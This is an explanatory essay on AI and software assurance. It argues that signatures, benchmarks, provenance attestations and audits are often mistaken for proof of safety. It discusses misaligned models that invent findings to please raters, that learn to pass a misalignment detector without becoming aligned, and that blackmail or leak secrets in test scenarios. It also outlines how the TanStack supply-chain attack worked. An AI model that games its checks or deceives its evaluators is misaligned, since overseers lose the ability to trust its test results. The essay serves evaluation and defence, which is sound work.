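# Mistaking verification of one safety property for another in AI assurance

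## What an assurance claim is, and how one property is taken for another

Assurance uses evidence and argument to give someone justified confidence in a stated claim about a system. Engineers use it for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, and AI developers now apply it to AI models. They test a model, sign its files, invite specialists to attack it and pay auditors to inspect how the company works. Each check examines one property. A reader who cares about a different property, usually whether the system is safe, can easily mistake the result for evidence of that property.

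Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI tool that drafts discharge summaries from doctors' notes. The vendor supplies a digitally signed model file, an evaluation report on 10,000 test cases, a summary of a red-team exercise (in which specialists tried to make the model misbehave) and an audit certificate. The purchasing committee reads everything and concludes that the tool is safe.

All four documents can be genuine and accurate while that conclusion is false. The signature ties the file to whoever signed it. The evaluation report covers 10,000 cases, the red-team summary covers the attacks that the specialists tried in the time they had, and the certificate covers the vendor's procedures. The committee wanted to know whether the tool will harm patients on its wards, and it inferred an answer from documents about other things. Buyers mostly have to rely on the documents they receive, because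 outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether the leading AI developers' safety and security claims are accurate (Brundage et al., 2026).

### Claims, verification and validation

The field's international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. It defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that some well-defined property stays within certain limits, with a stated uncertainty, for a stated time and under stated conditions. "It is safe" specifies none of these. A vendor could instead say, "Version 4.1 will omit a recorded drug allergy from fewer than one summary in 5,000 this year, on general wards where doctors type their notes in English," and would then need to add only a figure for how sure it is.

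The word "assurance" can mislead. In the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, one definition of *security assurance* covers only confidence that a system's security controls are effective. A vendor could provide an "assurance report" in that sense without addressing harm to patients.

Engineers also distinguish verification, which is checking that a system meets its written specification, from validation, which is checking that it does what its users need. Suppose the hospital's tool copies every entry from the allergy table, as its specification requires, but the doctors on one ward write new allergies in free text. The tool passes verification but fails validation on that ward because it misses those allergies. Jeon (2026) describes a similar real case in *Silent Success*, a paper on nine failures of checking. A set of files meant to preserve the state of a database all existed, had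 a plausible size, opened with the expected statement and matched their recorded hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents). Yet none of them would load, and the first attempt to restore them into an empty database exposed the faults within seconds.

### Safety, security, alignment and compliance

The committee's word "safe" also covers several properties, and a system can have one without another. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. That definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, and Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, compares it with the standard definition of information security, which is keeping information confidential, intact and available. Zhao borrows Bloomfield and Rushby's shorthand that safety is about the harm a system may do to its surroundings, while security is about the harm its surroundings may do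 to the system. For example, it is a safety failure if the hospital's tool omits a penicillin allergy from a summary when no attacker is involved. It is a security failure if someone hides an instruction in a referral letter and the tool responds by copying out another patient's record.

In *AI Safety Part I*, a Stanford lecture, Stamos defines alignment as an AI system pursuing the goals its designers intend. A model is misaligned, for example, if it has learned to invent examination findings to fill gaps in the notes because the people who rated its training outputs preferred summaries that looked complete. This is true even if nobody has yet been harmed. A second common confusion is over what developers mean when they call a model aligned. They usually mean that it seems aligned to them, according to the essay *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, but a listener may think they have proof.

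Compliance means meeting the requirements of a law, a standard or an organisation's own policy. If a vendor's contract requires it to delete consultation recordings after 30 days and it does so, it complies on that point. The allergy may still go missing even if the vendor meets every other requirement.

People blur these properties partly because they affect one another. In Zhao's example, engineers argue that a self-driving car is safe because they have a mitigation for every hazard they identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on software updates and installs an update that changes the thresholds of the car's perception system. This is a security threat, but it defeats the safety claim. Chinese technical writing commonly uses one word, *anquan*, for both properties, and Zhao argues that a reviewer using that word may ask only whether the hazard analysis is thorough, and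 not for a threat model (a statement of who might attack and with what means). English has separate words, but a committee that uses "safe" to cover every property has the same problem.

### The premise between the check and the belief

In mistakes like the hospital's, a check C establishes that a system has property P, but the reader concludes that it has property Q. Inferring Q from P requires a linking premise that a system with P also has Q, and in most cases nobody has written this premise down.

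In the vocabulary of ISO/IEC/IEEE, an argument is valid only if the truth of its premises guarantees the conclusion, and sound only if it is valid and its premises are true. The committee's argument is invalid as it stands. Adding a premise such as "a tool that passes these 10,000 cases will not harm patients on our wards" makes it valid. Once that premise is written down, the committee can see that it has been relying on it, and can ask a ward doctor or a statistician whether it is true.

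P and Q can differ in the property itself. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They consider three claims that someone might make about a model with a high score. They judge the claim that it answers questions of this type accurately to be mostly supported. The claim that it answers graduate-level questions across specialised sciences would need more evidence, for example from medicine or engineering and from open-ended questions. They judge the claim that it has general reasoning ability to be largely unsupported. They describe these ratings as subjective. Because the score is the same in all three cases, they tie the validity of a test to how someone interprets its result.

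The object of a claim can change as well. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), an earlier edition of the vocabulary, observes that claims usually relate to specified versions of a product. A complete system also includes the staff and facilities needed to use it in its intended environment. An evaluation of the model on the vendor's computers covers much less than the system in use on a ward, where a tired doctor has thirty seconds to check each draft.

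The conditions can also change between the test and actual use, as when the vendor tested typed notes but the hospital dictates them. Even under the same conditions, a system can pass a check early in a run and fail it later. Jeon describes a fault in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, in which a counter of free cache slots rose by 1,500 with every step although the cache could hold only 8,192. A check after the first step would have passed, because the counter was at exactly 8,192. By the sixth step it had reached 15,692.

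Finally, a reader can keep the property, the object and the conditions as they were and still believe something stronger than the check established.

### What 10,000 clean tests support

Suppose the vendor's evaluation report records no omitted allergy in 10,000 test cases. A reader could draw at least four claims from that result, each needing something that the one above it does not.

| Claim | What it needs in addition |
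|---|---|
| Nobody saw a failure | An honest record of the results |
| The model passed the suite | All 10,000 cases ran, and the scoring would have caught an omission |
| Deployment will be free of the failure | The cases resemble the hospital's patients, the tool and its use stay the same, and the true failure rate is low enough for years of work |
| The failure is impossible | An argument that covers every possible input, which no sample can supply |

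Passing the suite does not show that the deployed system will never fail, though this is the easiest inference to make. This is true even under the generous assumptions that the 10,000 cases are a random draw from the summaries the hospital will produce and that the scoring is perfect. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a run with no failures is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.0003. A clean run therefore lets the vendor rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above roughly one in 3,300. At that rate, a hospital that writes 200,000 such summaries a year could still have about 60 a year that omit an allergy. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the suite would come out clean nine times in ten, and the hospital would still see about two omissions a year.

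### A release gate that passed on checks it never ran

Even the small inference from "nobody saw a failure" to "the system passed the suite" can be wrong. Jeon's main case is a simple example. A software team had a release gate, an automatic check that blocks a new version if it finds a problem. The gate ran a set of specifications, each describing a condition that the team's detection software should find in stored sensor readings. Two of the gate's cases were false-positive checks, meant to confirm that the detector stays silent when it should.

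On the recorded run, one database was not yet initialised. Every specification that read from it raised an error, and the gate marked those cases, including both false-positive checks, "unavailable". The gate also ran only six of its eight consistency checks, and it returned PASS after 48 seconds.

The gate ran as programmed. One rule counted the failures among the cases that had produced a result and passed the build if there were none. With no results, there were no failures to count, so the build passed. Another rule combined the results into a single value and reported a failure only if that value was false, so a marker meaning "no answer" also passed. Both rules treated "no violation observed" as "no violation occurred". That inference assumes that every check that should have run did run, but no step in the gate compared the number that should have run with the number that did. The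 builds kept passing for about two weeks.

The repair made the premise explicit. The gate now works out from the case definitions how many checks to expect, and it has a third verdict beside pass and violation, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The next build failed on the same six checks out of eight that had been passing for a fortnight. The gate still did not check another premise, that a specification which runs also detects what it should. Separate work later found one detector that was firing by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points. If it had stopped firing, the repaired gate would still have passed the build.

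Jeon is one engineer reporting on a private, anonymised system that others cannot inspect. The paper's eight further cases include two from public projects, and in all nine a weaker claim turned into a stronger one. But Jeon was looking for that pattern and did not count the systems without it, so the cases do not show how common the error is. Jeon also lists eleven instances that arose during the work itself, several of them in tools built to catch the error, which suggests that being aware of it does not reliably prevent it.

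### The same error in older safety arguments

In 2006 Greenwell, Knight and colleagues catalogued faults of this kind in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. They looked at safety cases, the documents in which a developer sets out the evidence and argument that a system is safe to operate. Two of them read three real safety cases separately, marked the reasoning they thought faulty, and then agreed on a list. They found 29 fallacies in the safety case for a European plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft, 14 in the case for a proposal to manage all European airspace as one system, and 2 in the case for a Swiss radioactive waste repository in the Opalinus Clay formation.

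Of the 29, 16 were instances of "using the wrong reasons", or offering evidence that does not bear on the claim. The aircraft plan, for example, claimed there was enough direct evidence that the design of flight-crew training was valid. Only one of its four premises concerned validity. The other three stated that the planners had specified various parts of the training. Like the hospital, the plan used evidence of one property ("specified") as evidence of another ("valid"). The airspace proposal changed the object instead, arguing from the safety of each region to the safety of the whole. It left out what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next.

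The counts are rough. Fifteen of the 16 concerned one inference that the document repeated, and the two reviewers often flagged different passages. Two of the three safety cases were preliminary, and the authors judged only the form of the arguments, not whether the airspace or the repository was safe. Still, people whose job was to argue carefully about safety wrote all three, and each contained some faulty reasoning.

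Greenwell and colleagues used this reading and five existing lists of fallacies to build a taxonomy of 33 fallacies in eight groups. Several describe the shifts above under other names. "Fallacious composition" is the airspace error. "Unrepresentative sample" applies when the vendor's test cases do not resemble the hospital's patients. "Oversimplification" covers evidence from a model of a system when nobody has shown that the model matches the system.

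The fallacy closest to the release gate and the 10,000 clean tests is "arguing from ignorance", which means supporting a claim only with the absence of evidence against it. The authors allow an exception when the argument cites a sufficiently exhaustive search for counter-evidence that found none. One of the two reviewers classified a passage of the Opalinus Clay case as this fallacy, but both later agreed that its reasoning was not fallacious. The hospital's vendor could ask for the same exception if it could show that its tests would probably have revealed any tendency of the tool to omit allergies.

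## When passing one check is evidence for a different property

The hospital's vendor has a good defence of its documents. Nobody can observe today whether a tool will harm patients next year, so the purchasing committee has to rely on indirect evidence. The same is true of most properties people care about in AI systems, such as honesty, or good behaviour under attacks nobody has invented yet.

Indirect checks can also work very well. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give the thermometer as an example. People first judged heat by touch. A column of mercury does not feel like heat, but it rose when things felt hotter, different observers read the same value from it, and samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading each time. The kinetic theory later explained these results. By then people trusted the thermometer more than the sense of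 touch they had first tested it against.

### How much a pass should change a belief

The committee's linking premise was that a tool that passes will not harm patients. A weaker premise is often enough, namely that tools with the property pass much more often than tools without it. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation. If Q is the property that the committee cares about, then

P(Q | pass) = P(pass | Q) × P(Q) / P(pass)

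The same equation holds with "not Q" in place of Q. Dividing the first by the second removes P(pass):

P(Q | pass) / P(not Q | pass) = [P(Q) / P(not Q)] × [P(pass | Q) / P(pass | not Q)]

The left side is the odds of Q after a pass, and the first bracket is the odds before it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, a pass gives no information about Q. If no system without Q can pass, the ratio is infinite and a pass proves that the system has Q, as the committee had assumed.

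Suppose that 80 per cent of the tools on the market are safe for the hospital's wards, that 95 per cent of those pass the check, and that 60 per cent of the others pass too. Out of 1,000 tools, 760 safe ones and 120 unsafe ones pass. A tool that passes is therefore safe with probability 760/880, so a pass raises the committee's confidence only from 80 to about 86 per cent. The increase is small because the likelihood ratio is only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. A failure would change the committee's confidence more, lowering it to one in three, because 40 of the 120 tools that fail are safe.

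The 60 per cent pass rate for unsafe tools is the hardest figure to obtain, because someone has to run the check on tools already known to be unsafe, but it matters a great deal. The essay *calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97 per cent pass rate means very different things depending on whether the test's sensitivity (here, the share of bad systems it catches) is 60 or 99 per cent. The check above has a sensitivity of 40 per cent. If its sensitivity were 60 per cent and the other figures stayed the same, a pass would raise the committee's belief to about 90 per cent. With a sensitivity of 99 per cent, a pass would raise it to 99.7 per cent.

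### Goodhart's law

A check can become weaker evidence of safety when developers adjust their models to pass it. Suppose they work on the unsafe tools until 94 per cent of them pass, without making any of them safer. Now 760 safe tools and 188 unsafe ones pass, so the likelihood ratio is 1.01, and a pass leaves the committee about 80 per cent confident that a tool is safe, the same as before the check. The pass rate across the market has still risen from 88 to 95 per cent, which looks like progress. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Developers can cause this without meaning to cheat, for example when training improves a model's behaviour only on the test.

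The strength of a pass as evidence of alignment depends on how the developer uses the test. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the research discussion site Alignment Forum, imagines a developer whose training ideas produce a misaligned model nine times in ten. The developer's test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass. If the developer penalises failures during training, the model will probably learn to pass without becoming aligned, and the chance that it is aligned stays near 10 per cent. If the developer instead saves the test for the end, discards any model that fails and starts again with another idea, a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. This procedure changes neither the prior odds of 1 to 9 nor the likelihood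 ratio of 9, so the resulting odds are even. The 50 per cent figure follows from the arithmetic, but the post acknowledges that the 10 per cent figure is an intuition about how training would go.

Real selection is less clean than this, because developers use earlier scores to choose what to try next and usually want the highest score they can get. They are therefore partly optimising for the test itself. A reader of the post objected that training ideas may succeed or fail together. If none of them works, a developer who keeps retraining until something passes will accept a misaligned model after ten attempts on average. The post also concedes that if only 1 per cent of models are aligned, and they pass twice as often as the rest, only about 2 per cent of the models that pass are aligned. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that developers have many proxies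 and should train on some while holding others in reserve. This seems right, since training on a proxy can also improve the property itself, and the developer then needs a different check to find out whether it did.

In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how much a test can overstate reliability once its results have been used to make repairs. They tested gates that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task, using work they had deliberately broken. The test set measured the gates well until they used the results to repair them. The repaired gates wrongly accepted none of 209 broken pieces of work, which, taken at face value, puts the false-acceptance rate below 1.8 per cent. They then froze the gates and broke the work in new ways, and the gates accepted 23.3 per cent of it.

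### Rare faults and rare successes

Even a check that nobody has optimised against can mislead people who look only at its accuracy. Suppose one discharge summary in 1,000 omits an allergy, and the hospital writes 200,000 a year. A checker that approves everything is right 99.9 per cent of the time but misses all 200 omissions. A better checker might catch 95 per cent of the omissions and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the good summaries. It would still miss ten omissions a year and would raise about 2,000 false alarms alongside 190 correct ones, so doctors might well start to ignore it.

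When correct results are rare, a checker can accept more wrong results than correct ones. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives an example in which an automated system proposes conclusions about a computer system's security, and only 1 per cent of them are correct. A checker accepts 90 per cent of the correct conclusions and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, it accepts 90 correct conclusions and 99 wrong ones, so an accepted conclusion is correct less than half the time.

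A benchmark's main score may not reveal that a model's answers have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, meaning they give no evidence of whether a case is safe. R-Judge asks a model to label 571 records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe, and 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines precision (how many "unsafe" labels are correct) with recall (how many unsafe records the model catches). *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a program answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.690. That beats five of the 21 models tested, all released in 2024–25, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. On balanced accuracy, which averages performance on the two kinds of record, the same program scores 0.5, no better than guessing.

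### Construct validity

These calculations need systems known to have the property and systems known to lack it. A nurse can identify an omitted allergy by checking the notes, but there is no agreed list of examples for honesty or harmlessness, so we can't simply count how often systems lacking these properties pass.

Psychologists had the same difficulty with traits such as anxiety, which people infer from behaviour because they cannot observe them directly. Psychologists call such a trait a construct, and a test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the construct its users say it measures. Cronbach and Meehl argued that researchers must investigate construct validity whenever they have no fully adequate standard to compare a test with. In their illustration, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when the students are told they have failed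 an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The positive correlations support the anxiety interpretation, and the near-zero ones make ambition unlikely. Later psychologists named these two kinds of evidence convergent and discriminant validity.

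In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) applied this approach to computer systems that estimate things like teacher effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. They pointed out that developers must infer such constructs from observable data, and that the assumptions they make can lead them to measure something other than what they intended. For instance, if a developer uses arrests to stand for crimes, the result depends partly on where the police patrol.

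Language-model benchmarks often leave those assumptions unexamined. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, selected from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The selection used a keyword search, screening by a language model and review by 29 experts. The reviewers found weaknesses in almost every paper. While 78.2 per cent of the papers defined what they set out to measure, nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

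These figures involve a fair amount of judgement. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers had moderate agreement (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for school mathematics, but they question using its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. They add that repeated effort to improve on a popular benchmark gradually fits new methods to its questions, even when developers act in good faith.

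### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A model may score well on a safety benchmark simply because it is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*. They gave each model a capability score, which was a weighted sum of its scores on 12 capability benchmarks, with the weights chosen so that the models differed as much as possible. This sum captured 71 per cent of the variation in the benchmark scores. They then correlated the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

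| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| GCG attacks | Resists computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's view | −0.67 |
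| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, so a developer could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when someone presents that kind of improvement as progress on safety.

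The choice of metric could determine how strongly calibration appeared to correlate with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. A direct measure of calibration error correlated with accuracy at only 0.20, but the Brier score, which people also use to measure calibration, correlated at 0.96. The Brier score is the squared calibration error plus the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the model is right at each level of confidence. If a model is nearly always right, *p* is close to 1 and this second term is close to zero, so an accurate model gets a good Brier score largely because it is accurate.

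A benchmark that correlates with capability can still be useful. If more capable models omit fewer allergies, a valid test of omissions has to correlate with capability, and patients benefit whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues grant that a benchmark can measure a real safety property and still track capability. In that case, they advise safety researchers to work on problems that making models larger will not solve. That advice is about where to spend research effort, while the committee is asking whether one tool is safe. The correlation matters to the committee mainly if a vendor offers the score as proof of special safety work, or if two equally capable tools are competing for the contract.

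A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good either, according to the same study. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused that study's data for nine benchmarks that do not track capability and found that many of them barely correlated with each other. The three jailbreak benchmarks were the exception. The others may measure separate properties, or some may measure very little.

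Later work mostly supports the 2024 finding. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for analysis. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024. Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, as one would expect if both kinds of benchmark measure caution but score it in opposite directions.

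Desai and colleagues also looked at BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

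The correlation between safety and capability depends on the tests and models used. Wang and colleagues compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with how often they avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones avoided these behaviors less often (a correlation of −0.44), but the correlation shrank to −0.16 with 40 models. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks (a correlation of −0.64 among seven models) disappeared when they tested 18. Buyers have reason to be wary of any such correlation based on a handful of models.

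### When the examined party supplies the answer

A check can also fail to show that a system has a property because the system itself supplies the value the check reads. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this a self-attested check and give a short proof that a system can pass one without having the property. If anything can pass the check, some answer satisfies it. A system that lacks the property can give that answer and pass, because it controls its own answer.

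The dependence is easy to miss in practice. In the authors' own software, every approval had to come with a written reason, and a check confirmed that the reason was not blank. The check called a function that belonged to the reason itself, so a blank reason built to return "looks-fine" from that function passed. In another case, a test of an installation program used a stand-in for the user's computer that always reported success, but many real computers refused the installation. Auditors who had not written the code found three such checks in unrelated parts of the software, which is too few to estimate how common they are.

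The proof shows that a bad system can pass, but not how often one will. If the hospital asks the vendor whether its tool ever omits allergies, a "no" is still some evidence, provided vendors with bad tools sometimes admit it or fear losing the contract if they lie. Laws that make companies report on themselves depend on similar incentives. To fix the problem, Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend taking the value from a source the examined party does not control. The committee could pick 200 past patients at random, run their notes through the tool, and compare the allergies in each draft with the hospital's own records.

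## A valid signature and harmless content

The hospital's purchasing committee can check the signature on the vendor's model file in seconds and learn something definite about its origin. Unless the committee can also trust what the vendor signs, the signature is not evidence that the tool is safe for patients.

### What hashing, signing and verifying establish

Signing starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of a 100-gigabyte model changes about half the bits of its hash. There are more possible files than hashes, so some files must share a hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. Finding a second file that matches a given hash by trial and error would take around 2^256 attempts, a number with 78 digits.

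On its own, a hash only lets someone compare two copies. If the vendor prints the hash on its download page, an attacker who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too. The vendor therefore signs the hash. It has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives to everyone. If H is the hash function and *m* is the file, the vendor computes

*s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*))

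and publishes the signature *s* with the file. The hospital hashes the copy it received, *m′*, and computes

Verify(public key, H(*m′*), *s*)

A valid result establishes that these bytes are unchanged since someone signed them with the vendor's private key. Even this holds only if the public key really is the vendor's, nobody else has used the private key, and the scheme is unbroken. The last premise looks weaker since December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from a US government notice that the affected cryptography probably includes elliptic-curve schemes that many signatures use.

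The software around the mathematics can also be faulty. Sigstore, a set of free signing tools, ties each signature to a login so that developers do not have to guard a key for years. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that let someone with a single stolen login token gain permanent signing access.

Even if every premise holds, the vendor can sign a tool that omits allergies. A signature also stays valid after the vendor learns of a fault. If version 4.0 misses allergies that doctors type as free text and version 4.1 corrects this, a hospital that installs 4.0 by mistake will still see a successful verification. To conclude that a signed file is harmless, the committee needs the linking premise that this vendor signs only harmless files. For that to be true, the vendor must be honest, must have tested the file well enough to know it is harmless, and must have kept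 anyone else from altering it before signing.

### The browser padlock

The most familiar signature check is probably the padlock that web browsers show beside an address. It appears when a site uses HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol. The site's server proves that it holds a private key, and a certificate authority has signed a statement that the key belongs to that domain name. Nobody in between can then read or alter the traffic. But the connection can be just as private when someone mistypes a hospital's address and lands on a fraudster's copy of its login page.

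Google's Chrome team reported in *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) that only 11 per cent of participants in a 2021 study understood precisely what the padlock icon meant. The team had redesigned the icon in 2016 because many people misunderstood it. The test was strict, so the other 89 per cent did not necessarily all take the padlock to mean "trustworthy site". The team still considered the confusion harmful, because nearly all phishing sites use HTTPS and therefore also showed the padlock.

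The padlock may once have been better evidence of a site's honesty. In 2013, according to the Chrome team, only 14 per cent of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS, and a fraudster had to go to some trouble to get a certificate. By 2023, more than 95 per cent of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS. Nearly all honest sites and nearly all phishing sites showed the padlock, so its likelihood ratio for honesty was close to 1, although it still indicated the same thing about the connection as before.

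Browser makers responded by making the symbol less reassuring. Mozilla turned Firefox's green padlock grey in 2019. In September 2023, Chrome replaced the padlock on desktop with a settings icon, which the team chose partly because it does not suggest trustworthiness. Chrome still labels pages without HTTPS "Not secure".

US government websites use the padlock more carefully. The banner above a December 2026 statement by NIST (2026) says that a lock means "you've safely connected to the .gov website" and that a .gov address belongs to an official government organisation. A visitor needs the second fact to conclude that a securely connected site is official, and that fact holds because the government restricts who can register a .gov name.

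### Provenance attestations

A bare signature gives no information about how someone made a file. Developers can add this with a provenance attestation, a signed record of where the file came from and what process produced it. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* sets out a common format for attestations, with three main parts:

- The subject is the file that the statement is about, identified by its hash.
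- The predicate type identifies the kind of claim, such as build provenance or the result of a vulnerability scan.
- The predicate contains the claim itself. For build provenance, this includes the system that built the file and the source code it started from.

Software matches an attestation to its subject purely by hash, so if the hospital's vendor retrains its model and keeps the old file name, the old attestation does not apply to the new file. But a scan result and a build record come in the same signed form, so a buyer who hears only that a file "has a valid attestation" does not know what the signer claimed. The claim may also be false, and a valid signature only helps to show who made it.

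SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that grades the build, the process of turning source code into an installable package. Its Build levels run from 0 to 3. At Level 1, provenance exists but is trivial to forge.

At Level 2 the developer builds the software on a hosted platform, which generates and signs the provenance itself. This protects the package against tampering after the build and stops an impostor from publishing a package with provenance from someone else's source code repository. According to the specification, forging provenance at this level takes a deliberate attack, "though this may be easy to perform".

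Level 3 protects the build while it runs. The platform must prevent one run from influencing another, even within the same project, and must keep the secrets used to sign the provenance away from developer-defined steps. An attacker would then need to exploit a vulnerability that most adversaries could not. Neither level covers what the source code does, so a developer who writes malware can build it faithfully at Level 3.

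### TanStack, 11 May 2026

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building websites. Developers install them from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, which displays provenance for packages that have it.

On 10 May 2026 an attacker proposed a harmless-looking change to TanStack's code. One of the project's automated workflows ran the proposed code with more access than a stranger's code should have, and the attacker used that access to plant files in a store that the release process shared. When the maintainers accepted some unrelated changes the next day, the release process started and loaded the planted files. The malware could then take the temporary credential that identified the process to npm.

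Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, the attacker published 84 malicious package versions, two for each of 42 packages, according to OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). Installing any of them ran a program that collected passwords and keys for cloud services and code repositories, then tried to republish the victim's own packages with the same malware inside. The wider attack reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

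All 84 versions carried valid provenance. According to SLSA's account of the attack, the attestations correctly named the expected build system, TanStack's own repository and its release workflow. A user who checked these details would have accepted all 84 versions. People rely on the premise that whatever comes out of TanStack's release workflow is what its maintainers meant to release, because it is normally true, but in this attack it was false.

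Outside researchers noticed the malware within about 20 minutes, and TanStack learned of it from them. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports TanStack's admission that the attack could have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests. The two runs that published the packages both failed. Unlike in Jeon's release gate, where the checks never ran, a test here did catch a problem, but the malware had already published the packages. SLSA's account suggests raising an alarm whenever a failed run publishes something, which would have exposed the attack within minutes.

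Several reports also misread the provenance by describing the packages as carrying "valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations". The signatures were valid, but the level is a property of the build platform, and a user cannot establish it by verifying a signature. SLSA's maintainers pointed out that npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. A Level 3 platform must prevent one run from planting files in a store that another run uses, so it would have blocked this route. Anyone who believed the reports would have wrongly concluded that Level 3 protections had failed, when they were not in place.

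SLSA's maintainers have an interest in defending their specification, but readers can check the correction by comparing the published requirements with TanStack's description of the attack. The maintainers also concede that Level 3 would not have corrected the badly configured workflow that let the attacker in, and that attackers can exploit that kind of mistake in other ways, such as by stealing publishing credentials.

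One remedy is for independent parties to build the same source code on their own machines and compare the results with the published package. The TanStack malware was not in the source code that the maintainers had approved, so a clean rebuild would have differed from the published package. The comparison works only for software that builds identically each time, and it can't catch malware in the approved source.

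Attacks like this have also happened outside npm. In 2020 attackers inserted a back door into the build of SolarWinds' network-management software, and the company signed the infected updates and sent them to as many as 18,000 customers.

### Signed models, safe formats and scans

A language model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and some smaller files, including the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented a standard way to sign all of these files. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Their starting point was that organisations want to verify that models are authentic, untampered, and compliant with policies and regulations. A signature can help show that a model is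 authentic and untampered, but compliance needs other evidence.

Under the standard, a publisher lists every file in the model with its hash and signs the whole list. Verification therefore fails even if someone swaps only the tokenizer. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used this method to sign the models it publishes in its online catalogue, and it marks them with a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* mostly describes a verified model as authentic and unaltered, but the caption to its diagram describes it as "trusted".

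That post also shows the badge on Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them, and users verify them with NVIDIA's certificate. The signature therefore establishes that NVIDIA published these files. Users have to rely on NVIDIA's handling of the files for assurance that they match what Meta trained.

Google, which helped develop the signing software, wrote in its announcement that if the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised, signing "guarantees that each model user can trust the model". This is too strong unless "trust" means only that nobody has tampered with the model. A developer with perfectly secure computers can still train a model on bad data, or deliberately train it to do something harmful.

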